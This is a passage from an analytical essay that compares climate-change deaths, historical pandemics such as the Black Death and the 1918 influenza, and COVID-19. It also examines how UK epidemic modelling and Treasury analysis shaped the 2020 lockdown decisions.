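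Batibeniz and colleagues justify the comparison by pointing out that heat kills every year while pandemics are rare. They write that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 should come only once in 209 years. That number comes from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). For that paper, Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and worked out how often epidemics of each intensity occur, defining intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. At the observed rate of about 2.5 million COVID-19 deaths a year, they found an average gap of 59 years. The 209 years are for an epidemic eight times as deadly, which is their guess at what the virus would have done if nobody had tried to stop it.

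Batibeniz and colleagues therefore attached the waiting time for an uncontrolled pandemic to the death toll of a controlled one. The right waiting time for the actual toll is probably between 59 and 209 years, since Marani and colleagues used reported deaths and the excess deaths were much higher. The argument still holds, at least for New York, where even 59 years of heat at 1 °C of warming would kill more than five times as many people as the virus did in its worst year.

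The study was meant to make climate change feel urgent by comparing its death toll with one that people remember. It shows that in some cities heat will kill more people over a few decades than COVID-19 did in one year of the pandemic. Batibeniz and colleagues conclude more broadly that the effects of warming on human lives "are comparable to and may exceed mortality from COVID-19". That is true of deaths added up over many years, but for deaths in a single year it is true only in the worst cases.

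### Cold weather in South West England

In *Compound mortality impacts from extreme temperatures and the COVID-19 pandemic*, Lo, Mitchell and Gasparrini (2024) used recorded deaths rather than projections. They covered the ten regions of England and Wales from 30 January 2020 to the end of 2022. They removed every death with COVID-19 on the certificate, estimated how many of the remaining deaths were due to heat or cold, and compared that number with the COVID-19 toll. In South West England, heat and cold killed 8 percent more people than COVID-19.

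According to the University of Bristol press release *Research reveals more people died from hot or cold weather conditions*, Lo and Mitchell set out to look at the statistics after Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, told the 2021 climate summit that the climate crisis was a far bigger problem than COVID-19. The press release says their findings "clearly evidence such claims".

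Nearly all of the temperature deaths came from cold. In England and Wales, Lo and colleagues attribute 128,533 deaths to cold and 8,481 to heat, against 194,480 from COVID-19. Heat therefore killed about one person for every 23 who died of the virus. If the split between heat and cold was similar in the South West, heat deaths there were about 7 percent of COVID-19 deaths, and the region's temperature deaths exceeded its COVID-19 deaths only because of cold. In the other nine regions, deaths from heat and cold together ranged from 58 to 75 percent of the COVID-19 toll.

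Global warming makes cold days rarer, so the cold deaths can't count as climate deaths. Most of them are not due to extreme weather either. Lo and colleagues measured temperature deaths against the temperature at which the fewest people die, and most days in England and Wales are colder than that, so even an ordinary chilly day in March adds a few deaths to the total. Nobody could prevent all of these deaths, since that would require every day to be at the temperature with the lowest risk.

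Even the heat deaths are only partly due to climate change. A study of Switzerland's hot summer of 2022 found that 60 percent of the heat deaths there would not have occurred without human-caused warming. For Europe in the summer of 2026, Associated Press' *Europe's heat claims 50,000 lives. Climate change blamed for two-thirds of deaths* (2026) puts the share at nearly two thirds. If the share in England and Wales was similar, climate change caused between 5,000 and 6,000 of the heat deaths that Lo and colleagues found, which is less than 3 percent of the COVID-19 death toll.

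Milder winters may have offset the deaths that warming caused through heat. If cold would have killed just 5 percent more people in a climate without human influence, warming prevented about 6,400 deaths over the three years, more than it caused through heat. That effect is uncertain, so we cannot conclude from these figures that climate change killed more people than COVID-19 in England and Wales, or nearly as many.

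In the paper itself, Lo and colleagues argue for a more modest and better-supported conclusion, that health services should prepare for extreme weather and an epidemic at the same time. Over 70 days of heatwaves, heat and COVID-19 together killed 19 to 24 people per 100,000, depending on the region. Heat alone had killed 6 to 14 per 100,000 over the same number of heatwave days in the previous decade. Over 70 days of cold snaps, the combined toll of cold and COVID-19 was at least twice the earlier toll from cold alone.

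Heat and COVID-19 may also have made each other worse. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in England reached a record 40.3 °C, there were 91 more COVID-19 deaths than the daily average for that fortnight. Some people with COVID-19 on their death certificates might therefore have survived on a cooler day. This is a reason to distrust any ranking of the two hazards based on a gap as small as 8 percent.

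### The comparison in the other direction

Comparing only past deaths gives the opposite result from Gates's. WHO's estimate of deaths in two years of the pandemic is almost four times Colin Carlson's figure of four million deaths from warming since 2000. Per year, the virus killed roughly forty times as many people as warming did.

Carlson's estimate may well be too low, since the Lancet Countdown's figure is nearly three million for heat alone in eight of those years. A higher climate toll greatly narrows the gap but does not close it. Seven tenths of the record 710,000 heat deaths in 2023 is about 500,000, while there were 3.3 million excess deaths that year, according to WHO, even though the worst of the pandemic was over.

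These totals are good evidence that COVID-19 has been the deadlier hazard so far this century. They are nearly useless as evidence that governments can wait to cut emissions, because a count that stops in 2023 leaves out almost all the deaths that emission cuts could prevent.

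## What the historical record of plague and influenza can show

COVID-19 has killed many more people this century than warming has, but it killed a much smaller share of humanity than the worst epidemics on record. Writers have used those older epidemics to support opposite conclusions. In March 2020, the World Economic Forum's *From the Black Death to coronavirus* noted that some media outlets were calling the outbreak a "modern plague". It called the threat "negligible compared with historic outbreaks of plague", since COVID-19 had by then killed just over 3,000 people, while the Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population.

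History was soon used both for and against restrictions. *To Take On the Coronavirus, Go Medieval on It* (The New York Times, 2020) divided the ways of fighting epidemics into "the medieval and the modern" and described the modern way as surrender to the germ. Hoar's *Written evidence (CIC0451)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, argued against restrictions on the grounds that the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed as many people as COVID-19 or far more, and no government had shut the shops, pubs and restaurants.

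### Shares of the people then alive

*Societal Impacts of Pandemics* (Patterson, McIntyre and colleagues, 2021) puts the world's population at 365 million in the 1340s, 1.86 billion in 1918 and 7.8 billion in 2020. With populations this different, ranking pandemics by number of deaths can give the opposite order from ranking them by share of the population killed. On the lowest recent estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 17.4 million people, fewer than the 22.1 million excess deaths WHO estimates for 2020 to 2023, but more than three times as large a share of the world's population.

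| Epidemic | Population | Share that died | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | Eastern Roman Empire | 20–50%, or far less | Few records, unreliable chronicles |
| Black Death, 1347–1352 | Europe | Usually 30–60% | Records from only a few regions |
| Smallpox, other diseases and conquest, 1492–1600 | Indigenous peoples of the Americas | About 90% | Population before 1492 |
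| Influenza, 1918–1920 | World | 0.9–5.4% | Missing records in Asia and Africa |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | United States | About 0.65% | Incomplete death registration |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | World | About 0.3% | Modelled excess deaths |

The American figure for 1918 corresponds to the 675,000 deaths that Faust, Lin and del Rio (2020) give for the country in *Comparison of Estimated Excess Deaths in New York City*.

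Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts the population of the Americas at about 54 million before Columbus and 5.6 million in 1600. The difference includes deaths from war and slavery as well as from smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases. Researchers infer the pre-Columbian figure from archaeology, evidence of past land use and models, so it is uncertain.

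### Chronicles, coins and the plague of Justinian

Plague appeared in Egypt in 541, during the reign of the emperor Justinian, and spread around the Mediterranean. DNA from skeletons shows that the cause was *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that later caused the Black Death. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (White and Mordechai, 2020) describes a "maximalist" view in which the plague killed a quarter to a half of the Eastern Roman Empire, or 15 to 100 million people. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an estimate of 5.6 million deaths in the first wave, or 20 percent of the empire, which implies a population of 28 million. Half of that population is 14 million, which is below the low end of the maximalist range.

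The high estimates of the share who died rely heavily on chroniclers in Constantinople, the capital. John of Ephesus, an eyewitness, wrote that 300,000 people died there and that officials stopped counting at 230,000. The historian Procopius wrote that the worst of the disease lasted three months and that daily deaths reached 5,000, then 10,000 or more. He can't have meant an average, since even 5,000 a day for three months would be 450,000 deaths in a city of perhaps 500,000. Another author claimed that 99.9 percent of the population died, according to Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019).

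White and Mordechai used equations to model the number of healthy, infected and dead people in Constantinople each day, and in some versions the city's rats and fleas. In the version where people catch plague only from each other's coughs, a patient infects 0.08 people a day and dies after about 2.5 days, so each patient infects only 0.2 others and the outbreak dies out. But the rates they tested ran from 0.01 to 1 a day, and at 1 each patient infects 2.5 others and the outbreak grows quickly. The versions with rats and fleas kill more than half the city, in less time than Procopius described. The inputs are too uncertain for these models to show how many people died.

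*The Justinianic Plague* (Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) looked for traces of a catastrophe in written sources, laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen, ancient DNA and burials. None of the eight supported the highest estimates of the death toll. The pollen showed no decline in farming, and the frequency of group burials did not change, whereas it did after the Black Death.

The historian Peter Sarris thinks these "plague sceptics" misread the evidence, according to a University of Cambridge press release. Some had counted how few ancient texts mention the plague, but Sarris objects that ancient authors wrote about different subjects. He also points to a law of 544 in which Justinian tried to hold down wages and prices because workers were exploiting a labour shortage. In the same period, the government issued lighter gold coins, the first cut in their weight since the 4th century.

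The wage law is good evidence that many workers had died, but it doesn't show what share died. A loss of a tenth or a fifth of the population might have led to such a law without leaving much trace in the pollen record. Comparisons that use "half the empire" as a benchmark for COVID-19 rely on a figure that historians may have to abandon.

### Pollen and the Black Death

The records of the Black Death are much better, since historians have tax and rent registers, parish records and court documents. Our World in Data lists estimates that the plague killed 39 percent of the population of Western Europe, and 40 percent, 51 to 58 percent or over 60 percent of the population of Europe. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* gives 65 percent, or 80 million people, which implies a European population of about 123 million. Our World in Data's own estimate of 50 million deaths,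 or 50 to 60 percent, implies a population of at most 100 million. The estimates therefore differ on Europe's population as well as on the number of deaths.

Historians have revised the plague's death toll upwards, partly because older studies relied too much on the nobility, who ate better and lived in cleaner conditions than most people. The surviving records come mainly from parts of England, France, Italy and Spain. Many of them cover towns, although at least three quarters of people in every region lived in the countryside.

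Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, tested whether the rest of Europe suffered as badly. Pollen settles in lakes and wetlands every year, and the mud preserves it in layers that can be sampled by drilling cores. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so if half the farmers had died, cereal pollen should have fallen and tree pollen should have risen as forest spread over abandoned fields. The study compared the century before the Black Death with the century after, using 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries.

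Tax payments to the pope provided an independent check on the pollen method in Sweden and Poland. Both records showed that Sweden declined and Poland grew. The pollen also showed sharp falls in cereal growing in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, while farming held steady or expanded in much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia.

This is strong evidence that the Black Death did not kill half the population everywhere. It is weaker evidence that some regions escaped, because pollen can't be converted into a number of deaths, and settlers clearing new land, as in Poland, could hide a moderate loss. Izdebski and colleagues also had too few usable sites to include central and northern England or the Low Countries. Still, their results favour the lower half of the usual 30–60 percent range for Europe as a whole.

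### How many people influenza killed in 1918

Even for the 1918 influenza pandemic, only a century ago, estimates of the number of deaths differ by a factor of almost six. Johnson and Mueller's *Updating the accounts* (2002) is the source of the common figure of 50 to 100 million. They argued that the official statistics were far too low because many places did not register deaths, records went missing and doctors misdiagnosed the disease.

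Estimates of how many people influenza killed in Japan in 1918–19 depend heavily on the method. Death records imply 0.47 to 0.88 percent of the population. In *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, Chandra (2013) used population counts for each prefecture and found a loss of about 3.7 percent, at least four times as much. Population counts also fall when people move away or have fewer children, so the true death rate may be somewhere in between.

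Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, reached a much lower total. They took death rates from all causes in 13 countries and British India and subtracted the rates of nearby years. After correcting for war deaths and long-term trends, they applied the average excess rate to the whole world and estimated 15 million deaths in 1918 and 2.5 million in 1919.

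There are two good reasons to doubt the highest estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic. If 100 million people had died worldwide, the death rate in India, which many accounts call the worst-hit country, would have been below the world average. Some of India's extra deaths also probably had other causes. Its death rate was already far above normal in the first eight months of 1918, before the deadliest wave arrived, and deaths rose steeply among children, whom the pandemic mostly spared elsewhere.

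But most of their 13 other countries were in western Europe, so they assume that people in China and Africa died at a rate much closer to Europe's than to India's. Our World in Data notes that many studies found higher influenza death rates in poorer countries. It also lists an older estimate of 18 million deaths in India alone, more than Spreeuwenberg and colleagues' 17.4 million for the whole world. Their figure is therefore probably close to the minimum, and 100 million looks too high.

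Patterson and colleagues report that the 1918 influenza pandemic caused 500 million infections and 17.4 to 50 million deaths, with a fatality rate of 2 to 3 percent. Those infections and deaths imply a fatality rate of 3.5 to 10 percent, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

### Testing the alarm and the dismissal

It was wrong to describe COVID-19 as "a modern plague". Patterson and colleagues put the fatality rate of untreated bubonic plague at 50 to 60 percent and that of COVID-19 at 0.25 to 3 percent, with the COVID-19 rate probably near the bottom of its range. Someone who prepared for plague would have prepared for a disease at least 15 times as deadly to those who caught it.

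The dismissal failed instead because the World Economic Forum article compared a finished epidemic with one that had barely started, whose toll later grew from 3,000 to more than 21 million. Hoar's comparison has the same problem. Our World in Data puts the 1957 and 1968 pandemics at about 2 million deaths each, less than 0.1 percent of the people then alive. COVID-19 went on to kill roughly four times that share.

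A fair comparison also has to consider who died. In 1918, deaths jumped among people aged 15 to 59 in every country Spreeuwenberg and colleagues studied, even in Denmark, where the overall death rate hardly moved. Older people may have had some protection from influenza they had caught decades earlier. COVID-19 mostly killed people who were old or already ill. For every 1,000 people alive at the time, influenza killed about 9 and COVID-19 killed about 3. If the average death took 35 years of life in 1918 and 10 in the recent pandemic, influenza took 315 life-years per 1,000 people and COVID-19 took 30. The 1918 toll is then more than ten times as large in life-years, compared with three times as large in deaths, which strengthens the case that COVID-19 was a much smaller disaster.

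Differences in medicine support the opposing argument. Doctors in 1918 had no ventilators, no vaccine, and no antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that often followed influenza. Medieval doctors recommended bloodletting and wine. Cholera, for example, killed 30 to 60 percent of people diagnosed with it during big outbreaks in many large 19th-century cities. It now kills between 0 and 10 percent, largely because of simple rehydration. An old death toll reflects how little people could do to treat a disease as well as how dangerous the germ was, and COVID-19 would have killed more people in 1918 than it did in 2020.

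The COVID-19 death toll also accumulated with restrictions, voluntary distancing and, from December 2020, vaccines in place. Marani and colleagues guessed that an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed eight times as many people. People who cite the actual toll to show that the response was excessive are using a number that the response helped to reduce.

People in earlier epidemics changed their behaviour too. Patterson and colleagues found little evidence that Native Americans isolated the sick when smallpox arrived in the 1520s. But in Harvard Gazette's *Harvard experts discuss the history of social distancing* (2021), the historian David Jones says that Native Americans often left afflicted areas, and that Indigenous leaders called off an 18th-century meeting with British soldiers for fear of smallpox. Few historical death tolls therefore show how many people a disease would kill if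 nobody changed their behaviour.

### Equal tolls, different remedies

A government could not use even an exact death toll for the Black Death to estimate how many coronavirus infections it could prevent by closing schools. Rat control and antibiotics would have saved many people from plague, but neither would do much to stop an airborne virus.

According to Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, smallpox in 1871–1872 and influenza in 1918 each killed about 550 people per 100,000 in the Netherlands. Influenza killed at a similar rate in most provinces, while smallpox killed more than 1,300 per 100,000 in two crowded western provinces and far fewer elsewhere. Smallpox also had a vaccine, and isolating infected people did much to limit its spread. A Dutch official who knew only the two national death rates would have seen no reason to treat the diseases differently, and would have missed the chance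 to prevent many of the smallpox deaths.

Hoar's argument has the same gap. Governments kept pubs open in 1957, but that doesn't show they were right to, or that closing pubs would have prevented no more deaths in 2020 than in 1957.

The claim that societies survived much worse is also a poor guide to acceptable risk, because a society can survive losses that it would have made large sacrifices to avoid. Europe's population did not recover from the Black Death until the middle of the 16th century. In the Americas, some peoples died out, and epidemics helped to destroy the societies that the Spanish conquered. Sarris warns against judging a pandemic by whether the society it struck collapsed, since the Roman state survived a plague that was still a disaster for it.

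### What history is good for

Past pandemics show that a new disease can be far worse than COVID-19 was, which matters for deciding how much to spend on preparation. Even on cautious estimates, plague killed about a third of Europe's population within a few years, and influenza killed close to 1 percent of the world's population or more in 1918–1919. Ancient World Magazine therefore took the criticism too far in 2020 when it argued that "comparison with past events has no bearing on modern mortality".

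Patterson and colleagues describe four pandemics by the share of the population killed, the fatality rate, the people most at risk, what doctors knew, how governments responded and what happened to the economy. Several of the patterns they found have little to do with how many people died. In India in 1918, influenza killed the lowest social class at three times the rate of other groups. The Italian government stopped a Milan newspaper from printing daily death counts, and American officials lost public trust by playing down the danger. Many places closed schools and banned gatherings, but too late to do much good.

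In 1377 Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, introduced one of the first official quarantines against plague, according to Origins' *Quarantino*. Governments were still separating travellers from residents in 2020, for much the same reason.

Patterson and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that the main danger of COVID-19 came from the control measures and not from the virus. Their count stops on 18 December 2020, at 1.7 million reported deaths, or 0.02 percent of the world's population, before the pandemic's deadliest year. Those deaths also occurred with the measures in place, so the small toll can't show that the measures were disproportionate. Two of their own examples weaken their conclusion. They report that Taiwan acted quickly and suffered little health or economic damage, and that Sweden avoided a lockdown but lost about as much economically as its neighbours because people stayed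 home anyway.

In De Gruyter's *Dangerous Comparisons*, the plague historian Merle Eisenberg recommends studying local responses instead of making global comparisons. The plague pandemic that spread from Hong Kong in 1894 killed millions in South Asia but only about 300 people in San Francisco over four decades. California's governor, Henry Gage, refused to admit that San Francisco had plague, because other states would have banned Californian goods, and he had the local medical expert fired. Eisenberg writes that the response worked only once politicians, health workers and residents had found an approach they could all support.

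## Epidemic models and the case made for restrictions in 2020

In March 2020, British ministers relied on epidemic models to estimate how many people the new coronavirus would kill if left unchecked, because they could not work this out from the Black Death or the 1918 influenza. These models project deaths from a few facts about a disease. The ministers' decisions are unusually well documented because a public inquiry has since published their testimony, Treasury evidence and much of the modelling.

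### From a reproduction number to a death toll

The simplest models are called compartmental because they sort the population into groups. Susceptible people can still catch the virus, infectious people can pass it on, and everyone else has recovered or died. If N is the population, S the number of susceptible people and I the number of infectious people, then each day:

new infections = β × I × S/N

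people who stop being infectious = γ × I

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if nobody were immune, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day. If β is 0.48 and γ is 0.2, people stay infectious for five days on average, and at the start each case infects 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 others. This number is called the basic reproduction number, R0. R is the number at any later time, after immunity or changes in behaviour have altered it. The epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

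If nobody changes their behaviour, R falls only because infectious people meet more and more people who are immune. With an R0 of 2.4, it reaches 1 when 42 percent of the population is still susceptible. New infections then start to fall, but a great many people are infectious at that moment and they go on infecting others. The share of the population *z* that catches the virus by the end solves the equation

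*z* = 1 − e^(−R0 × *z*)

which gives 88 percent. Multiplying that share by the population and by the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, gives the death toll.

The table is for a hypothetical town of 100,000 people where 100 have the virus and 0.9 percent of infected people die. It shows what happens if people's contacts stay at a given level for the whole epidemic.

| People each case infects, before immunity builds up | Share of the town infected | Deaths |
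|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 88% | 790 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 525 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 165 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9 |

Cutting contacts by more than a third, from 2.4 to 1.5, prevents only a third of the deaths. The smaller cut from 1.1 to 0.9 reduces deaths from 165 to 9, because the outbreak dies out instead of spreading. But in the last row 99,000 people are still susceptible. If they go back to their normal contacts while the virus is still around, nearly all of the 790 deaths will still happen.

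The toll is also proportional to the fatality ratio, which was hard to measure in early 2020 because nobody knew how many people had been infected. Ian Hall, a professor of molecular medicine, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9*.

### Report 9

That report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), came out on 16 March 2020 and was the most influential projection of the pandemic in Britain. Its model was more detailed than the one above. It simulated individual people, assigned them to households, schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods based on census and other data, and let the virus pass between those who met. In the simulation, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces,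 and a third elsewhere.

The main inputs were an R0 of 2.4, which they took from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and a fatality ratio of 0.9 percent. They projected that if nobody changed their behaviour, 81 percent of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The simple formula gives nearly the same toll for Britain: 65 million people × 0.81 × 0.009 is about 475,000. The American toll is lower relative to population, probably because Americans are younger on average.

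Ferguson and colleagues put the fatality ratio between 0.4 and 1.4 percent. Scaling their projected British toll by that range gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

Hospital capacity mattered as much to their conclusion as the death toll. They assumed that 4.4 percent of infected people would need a hospital bed, that 30 percent of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical care patients would die. At the peak, 180,000 people would need a critical care bed, and Great Britain could provide about 5,000. The projected 510,000 deaths do not include people who would have died because there was no bed.

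They then compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic but lets it run its course, with suppression, which pushes R below 1 and keeps it there.

| Scenario for Great Britain | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
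| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance everyone | 87,000 | About twice capacity |
| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 13,000 | About a third of capacity |

The death tolls for suppression cover two years. In the model, the government brings in distancing when hospitals find 100 new critical care cases in a week and lifts it when the weekly number falls to 25. Under the strictest package, distancing would be in force 77 percent of the time.

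The mitigation package in the table, applied for about three months, roughly halved deaths in the model. With school closures added, deaths fell by only about 30 percent compared with doing nothing. Closing schools held infections down for three months, so more people were still susceptible when the measures ended, as in the town with 99,000 susceptible people, and the second wave was larger.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They expected it to last until a vaccine was available, perhaps 18 months or more, and were not certain it would work for that long. They left the ethics and economics aside, apart from warning of enormous social and economic costs. Their conclusion therefore depends on a value judgement that no epidemic model can supply, that avoiding hundreds of thousands of deaths and hospitals having to turn away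 most critical patients is worth those costs. Many people would accept that judgement.

### A toll that nobody had seen

When the report came out, countries had confirmed 6,470 deaths from COVID-19 worldwide. The projected toll for Great Britain alone was almost 80 times that. The case for restrictions could hardly have rested on anything but a forecast. Ferguson and colleagues expected a measure to take two to three weeks to affect hospitals. An epidemic that doubles every five days, as this one roughly did, grows about eighteenfold in three weeks. A government that waits until the death toll is large enough to justify restrictions will therefore see a much larger toll before they work.

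The projection of 510,000 deaths was for a country where nobody changed their behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. The lower actual toll therefore doesn't show that the model was wrong, as some people claim. Frightened people would also have stayed at home without an order, saving some lives, so others are mistaken to credit the restrictions with the whole difference between projected and actual deaths.

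The projection's inputs held up fairly well. In a later study of English data, some of the same researchers estimated R0 at 2.8 and the fatality ratio in the first weeks at 1.0 percent. The projection was therefore probably about right for the case it described, but that case was never going to happen, which made the projection a weaker guide to policy.

A toll of 510,000 is about 780 deaths per 100,000 people. For a comparison with climate change, the closest equivalent is the Climate Impact Lab's estimate of 221 per 100,000, which leaves out income growth and adaptation, rather than its central estimate of 73, which includes both.

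Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor in 2020, recalled at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the government's scientific advisers changed their view around 16 March, when the Imperial modelling came out, and told ministers to act sooner. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate and keep their distance. It announced school closures on 18 March, ordered pubs and restaurants to close on 20 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

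Sunak said the aim was to keep the health service from being overwhelmed and was never to eliminate the virus. Hugo Keith, the Inquiry's lead counsel, suggested that ministers had not properly debated what would happen to hospitals if they waited another week. Sunak did not remember much challenge to the health service's figures and said he was in no position to dispute them. He did remember much talk of the overwhelmed hospitals in Lombardy, in northern Italy. The people in the room may have found the projection believable because of those scenes rather than because of the numbers.

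### The Treasury's side of the calculation

In March 2020 nobody had an estimate of a lockdown's cost to compare with the projected 510,000 deaths. Sunak told the Inquiry that no one had modelled such measures "with any precision". The Treasury's early work mostly estimated how many working days would be lost to isolation and school closures. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, published its first pandemic scenario on 14 April, three weeks after the lockdown began.

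Beckett (2023), the Treasury's chief economic adviser, described the department's later work in a written statement to the Inquiry. In May 2020, officials compared running the virus "hot", with fewer restrictions and more infections, to running it "cold", and considered what would happen if each strategy succeeded or failed. A hot strategy would do the least damage to the economy if it worked, but if it failed it would end in another lockdown, at very high cost.

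The choice is therefore a gamble. Suppose that the hot strategy costs 5 percent of a year's output if it works and 15 percent if it fails, while the cold one costs 9 percent for certain. Without counting deaths, the hot strategy is cheaper on average only if its chance of failing is below 40 percent. Clare Lombardelli, Beckett's predecessor, said in a 2022 speech that the lesson the Treasury drew was that "the best thing for the economy was to control the virus".

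If that is right, it changes the argument that compares the pandemic with climate change, which rests on the claim that society accepted costs C to limit COVID-19. If an uncontrolled virus would have caused much of the same economic damage, society gave up much less than C for the lives it saved. Britain's finances were under strain before the lockdown. According to Sunak, the government's cost of borrowing tripled in about a week in mid-March.

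The Treasury's best evidence on how much economic damage the restrictions caused came from the United States. In early August 2020, officials reviewed studies, including one by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, of why Americans had travelled, spent and worked less that spring. Estimates of the share of the fall due to voluntary distancing ranged from about 50 to 90 percent. At the top of that range, government orders would have caused only a tenth of the economic damage.

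The finding reduces the estimated benefits of restrictions as well as their costs. If people cut most of their contacts without being told to, a model that assumes no voluntary change in behaviour overstates how many infections the orders prevented. Suppose the orders caused 30 percent of the fall in activity and 30 percent of the fall in infections. The cost per life saved would then be about the same as if they had caused all of both. Voluntary distancing is therefore good evidence that lockdowns did not cause the whole recession, but little evidence that they were good value.

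On 18 August, officials showed Sunak a comparison of strategies. One was to advise people to take precautions, and another, called "Mandate", was to order them to. The first results suggested that advice might be a "sweet spot" between health and the economy if the government could keep people following it. Sunak's office asked officials to vary the assumptions about R, the fatality rate and immunity. The results at the end of the month suggested that the risk of a materially worse health outcome was much greater with advice than with orders. Advice kept R close to 1, so a slightly more infectious virus or a slightly less careful public could cause far more deaths, as the step from 0.9 to 1.1 does in the town of 100,000.

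Officials warned Sunak that they could not draw firm conclusions from this modelling, and Beckett says it could not settle choices such as whether to close schools. It is still useful evidence of the Treasury's thinking, though it comes from a statement the department prepared three years later for an inquiry into its own conduct.

The Treasury was also subsidising restaurant meals in August 2020, through Eat Out to Help Out. Sunak told the Inquiry that polling had found British people more reluctant than others to return to normal, and that the scheme was meant to protect about two million hospitality jobs by bringing customers back. Evidence that it raised infections is weak, but it paid people to give up some of the voluntary caution that a strategy based on advice would have depended on.

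### The exchange about QALYs

The obvious way to decide whether restrictions did more good than harm is to measure both in the same unit, and Sunak briefly tried to do this at his hearing in December 2023. Keith had asked whether he knew in June 2020 that the government's scientific advisers considered the reopening plans to be at the riskier end of the range. In his answer, Sunak mentioned a later study by academics at Imperial and Manchester that analysed the first lockdown in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and he said that the lockdown's costs were probably greater than its benefits. Keith replied, "I don't want to get into quality life assurance models", and repeated his question.

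David Paton, an economist and critic of lockdowns, wrote in UnHerd (2023) that Keith had shown he was unfamiliar with the most basic tool of health policy. Keith did get the name of QALYs wrong, and British health officials have long used them to decide which treatments to fund. But Paton read too much into Sunak's remark when he called it a striking admission that lockdowns may have been the wrong choice. Sunak was describing a study that he said he had not known about at the time, so it cannot explain what he did in 2020, and citing it was a poor answer to a question about what he had known that June.

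The exchange was still a missed opportunity, because nobody asked Sunak what the study had assumed. To calculate the QALYs that a lockdown saved, economists need to estimate how many people would have died without it, so they depend on epidemic models too.

### Following one number

The most disputed estimate of this kind in Britain is for a smaller change, starting the first lockdown a week earlier. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2020), a team at Imperial that included Ferguson, published the first version that December. They used a compartmental model with many more groups than the three above, including separate ones for age bands, care home residents and hospital wards. They fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients and tests in seven English regions, then reran it with the measures brought forward. In the rerun, deaths in the first wave fell by 21,000, from 36,700 to 15,700.

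In the journal version, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, a fall of 23,000, or 47 percent. Their estimate of actual deaths rose by almost a third between versions, but the number avoided hardly changed. The range for the earlier lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so it would have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000. They estimated that a lockdown one week later would have raised deaths to 132,800.

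The estimate counts deaths only up to 1 July 2020. Knock and colleagues note that, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have been immune. An earlier lockdown might therefore have only delayed some of the 23,000 deaths by a few months. The delay would still have helped a good deal, since doctors were getting better at treating the disease and the first vaccines arrived in December.

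### Wood and Wit's objection

Knock and colleagues also concluded that only a national lockdown had consistently brought R below 1. Wood and Wit, in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), rebuilt the model from the first version and found that this conclusion depended on how the model represented changes in behaviour.

The original model describes the rate at which people infect each other as a series of straight lines, which can change direction only on 12 dates that the researchers chose in advance. Three of these dates are in March 2020: the 16th, when the government advised people to work from home, the 23rd, when it announced the lockdown, and the 25th, when the lockdown took full effect. The model has no such date for the public information campaign of 4 March, the advice to isolate on the 13th or the closures of the 20th. If people sharply cut their contacts on 20 March,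 the line could not change direction until the 23rd, and the model would attribute the drop in infections to the lockdown.

Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve that could bend at any time to fit the data. They also corrected the assumed delays between infection, symptoms and hospital admission. In their version, R was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown. They checked that this did not result from making the curve too smooth, which could have spread a sudden drop on 24 March over the days before it. Other researchers got the same result by reconstructing daily infections more directly from the data.

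They went further and argued that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to say how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. A model can fit past data well and still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. This one, for example, leaves out transmission before symptoms appear and cannot separate the effects of policy from those of the weather.

I find the objection about the dates the stronger of the two.

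Changing the dates reversed a main conclusion of the study. By contrast, every epidemic model leaves something out, and few of the omissions would make an earlier start useless. Wood and Wit think the earlier measures did more than Knock and colleagues allowed, but they do not claim that lockdowns had no effect. Some of those earlier measures, such as closing schools and pubs, were restrictions too.

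### "Modelling has established"

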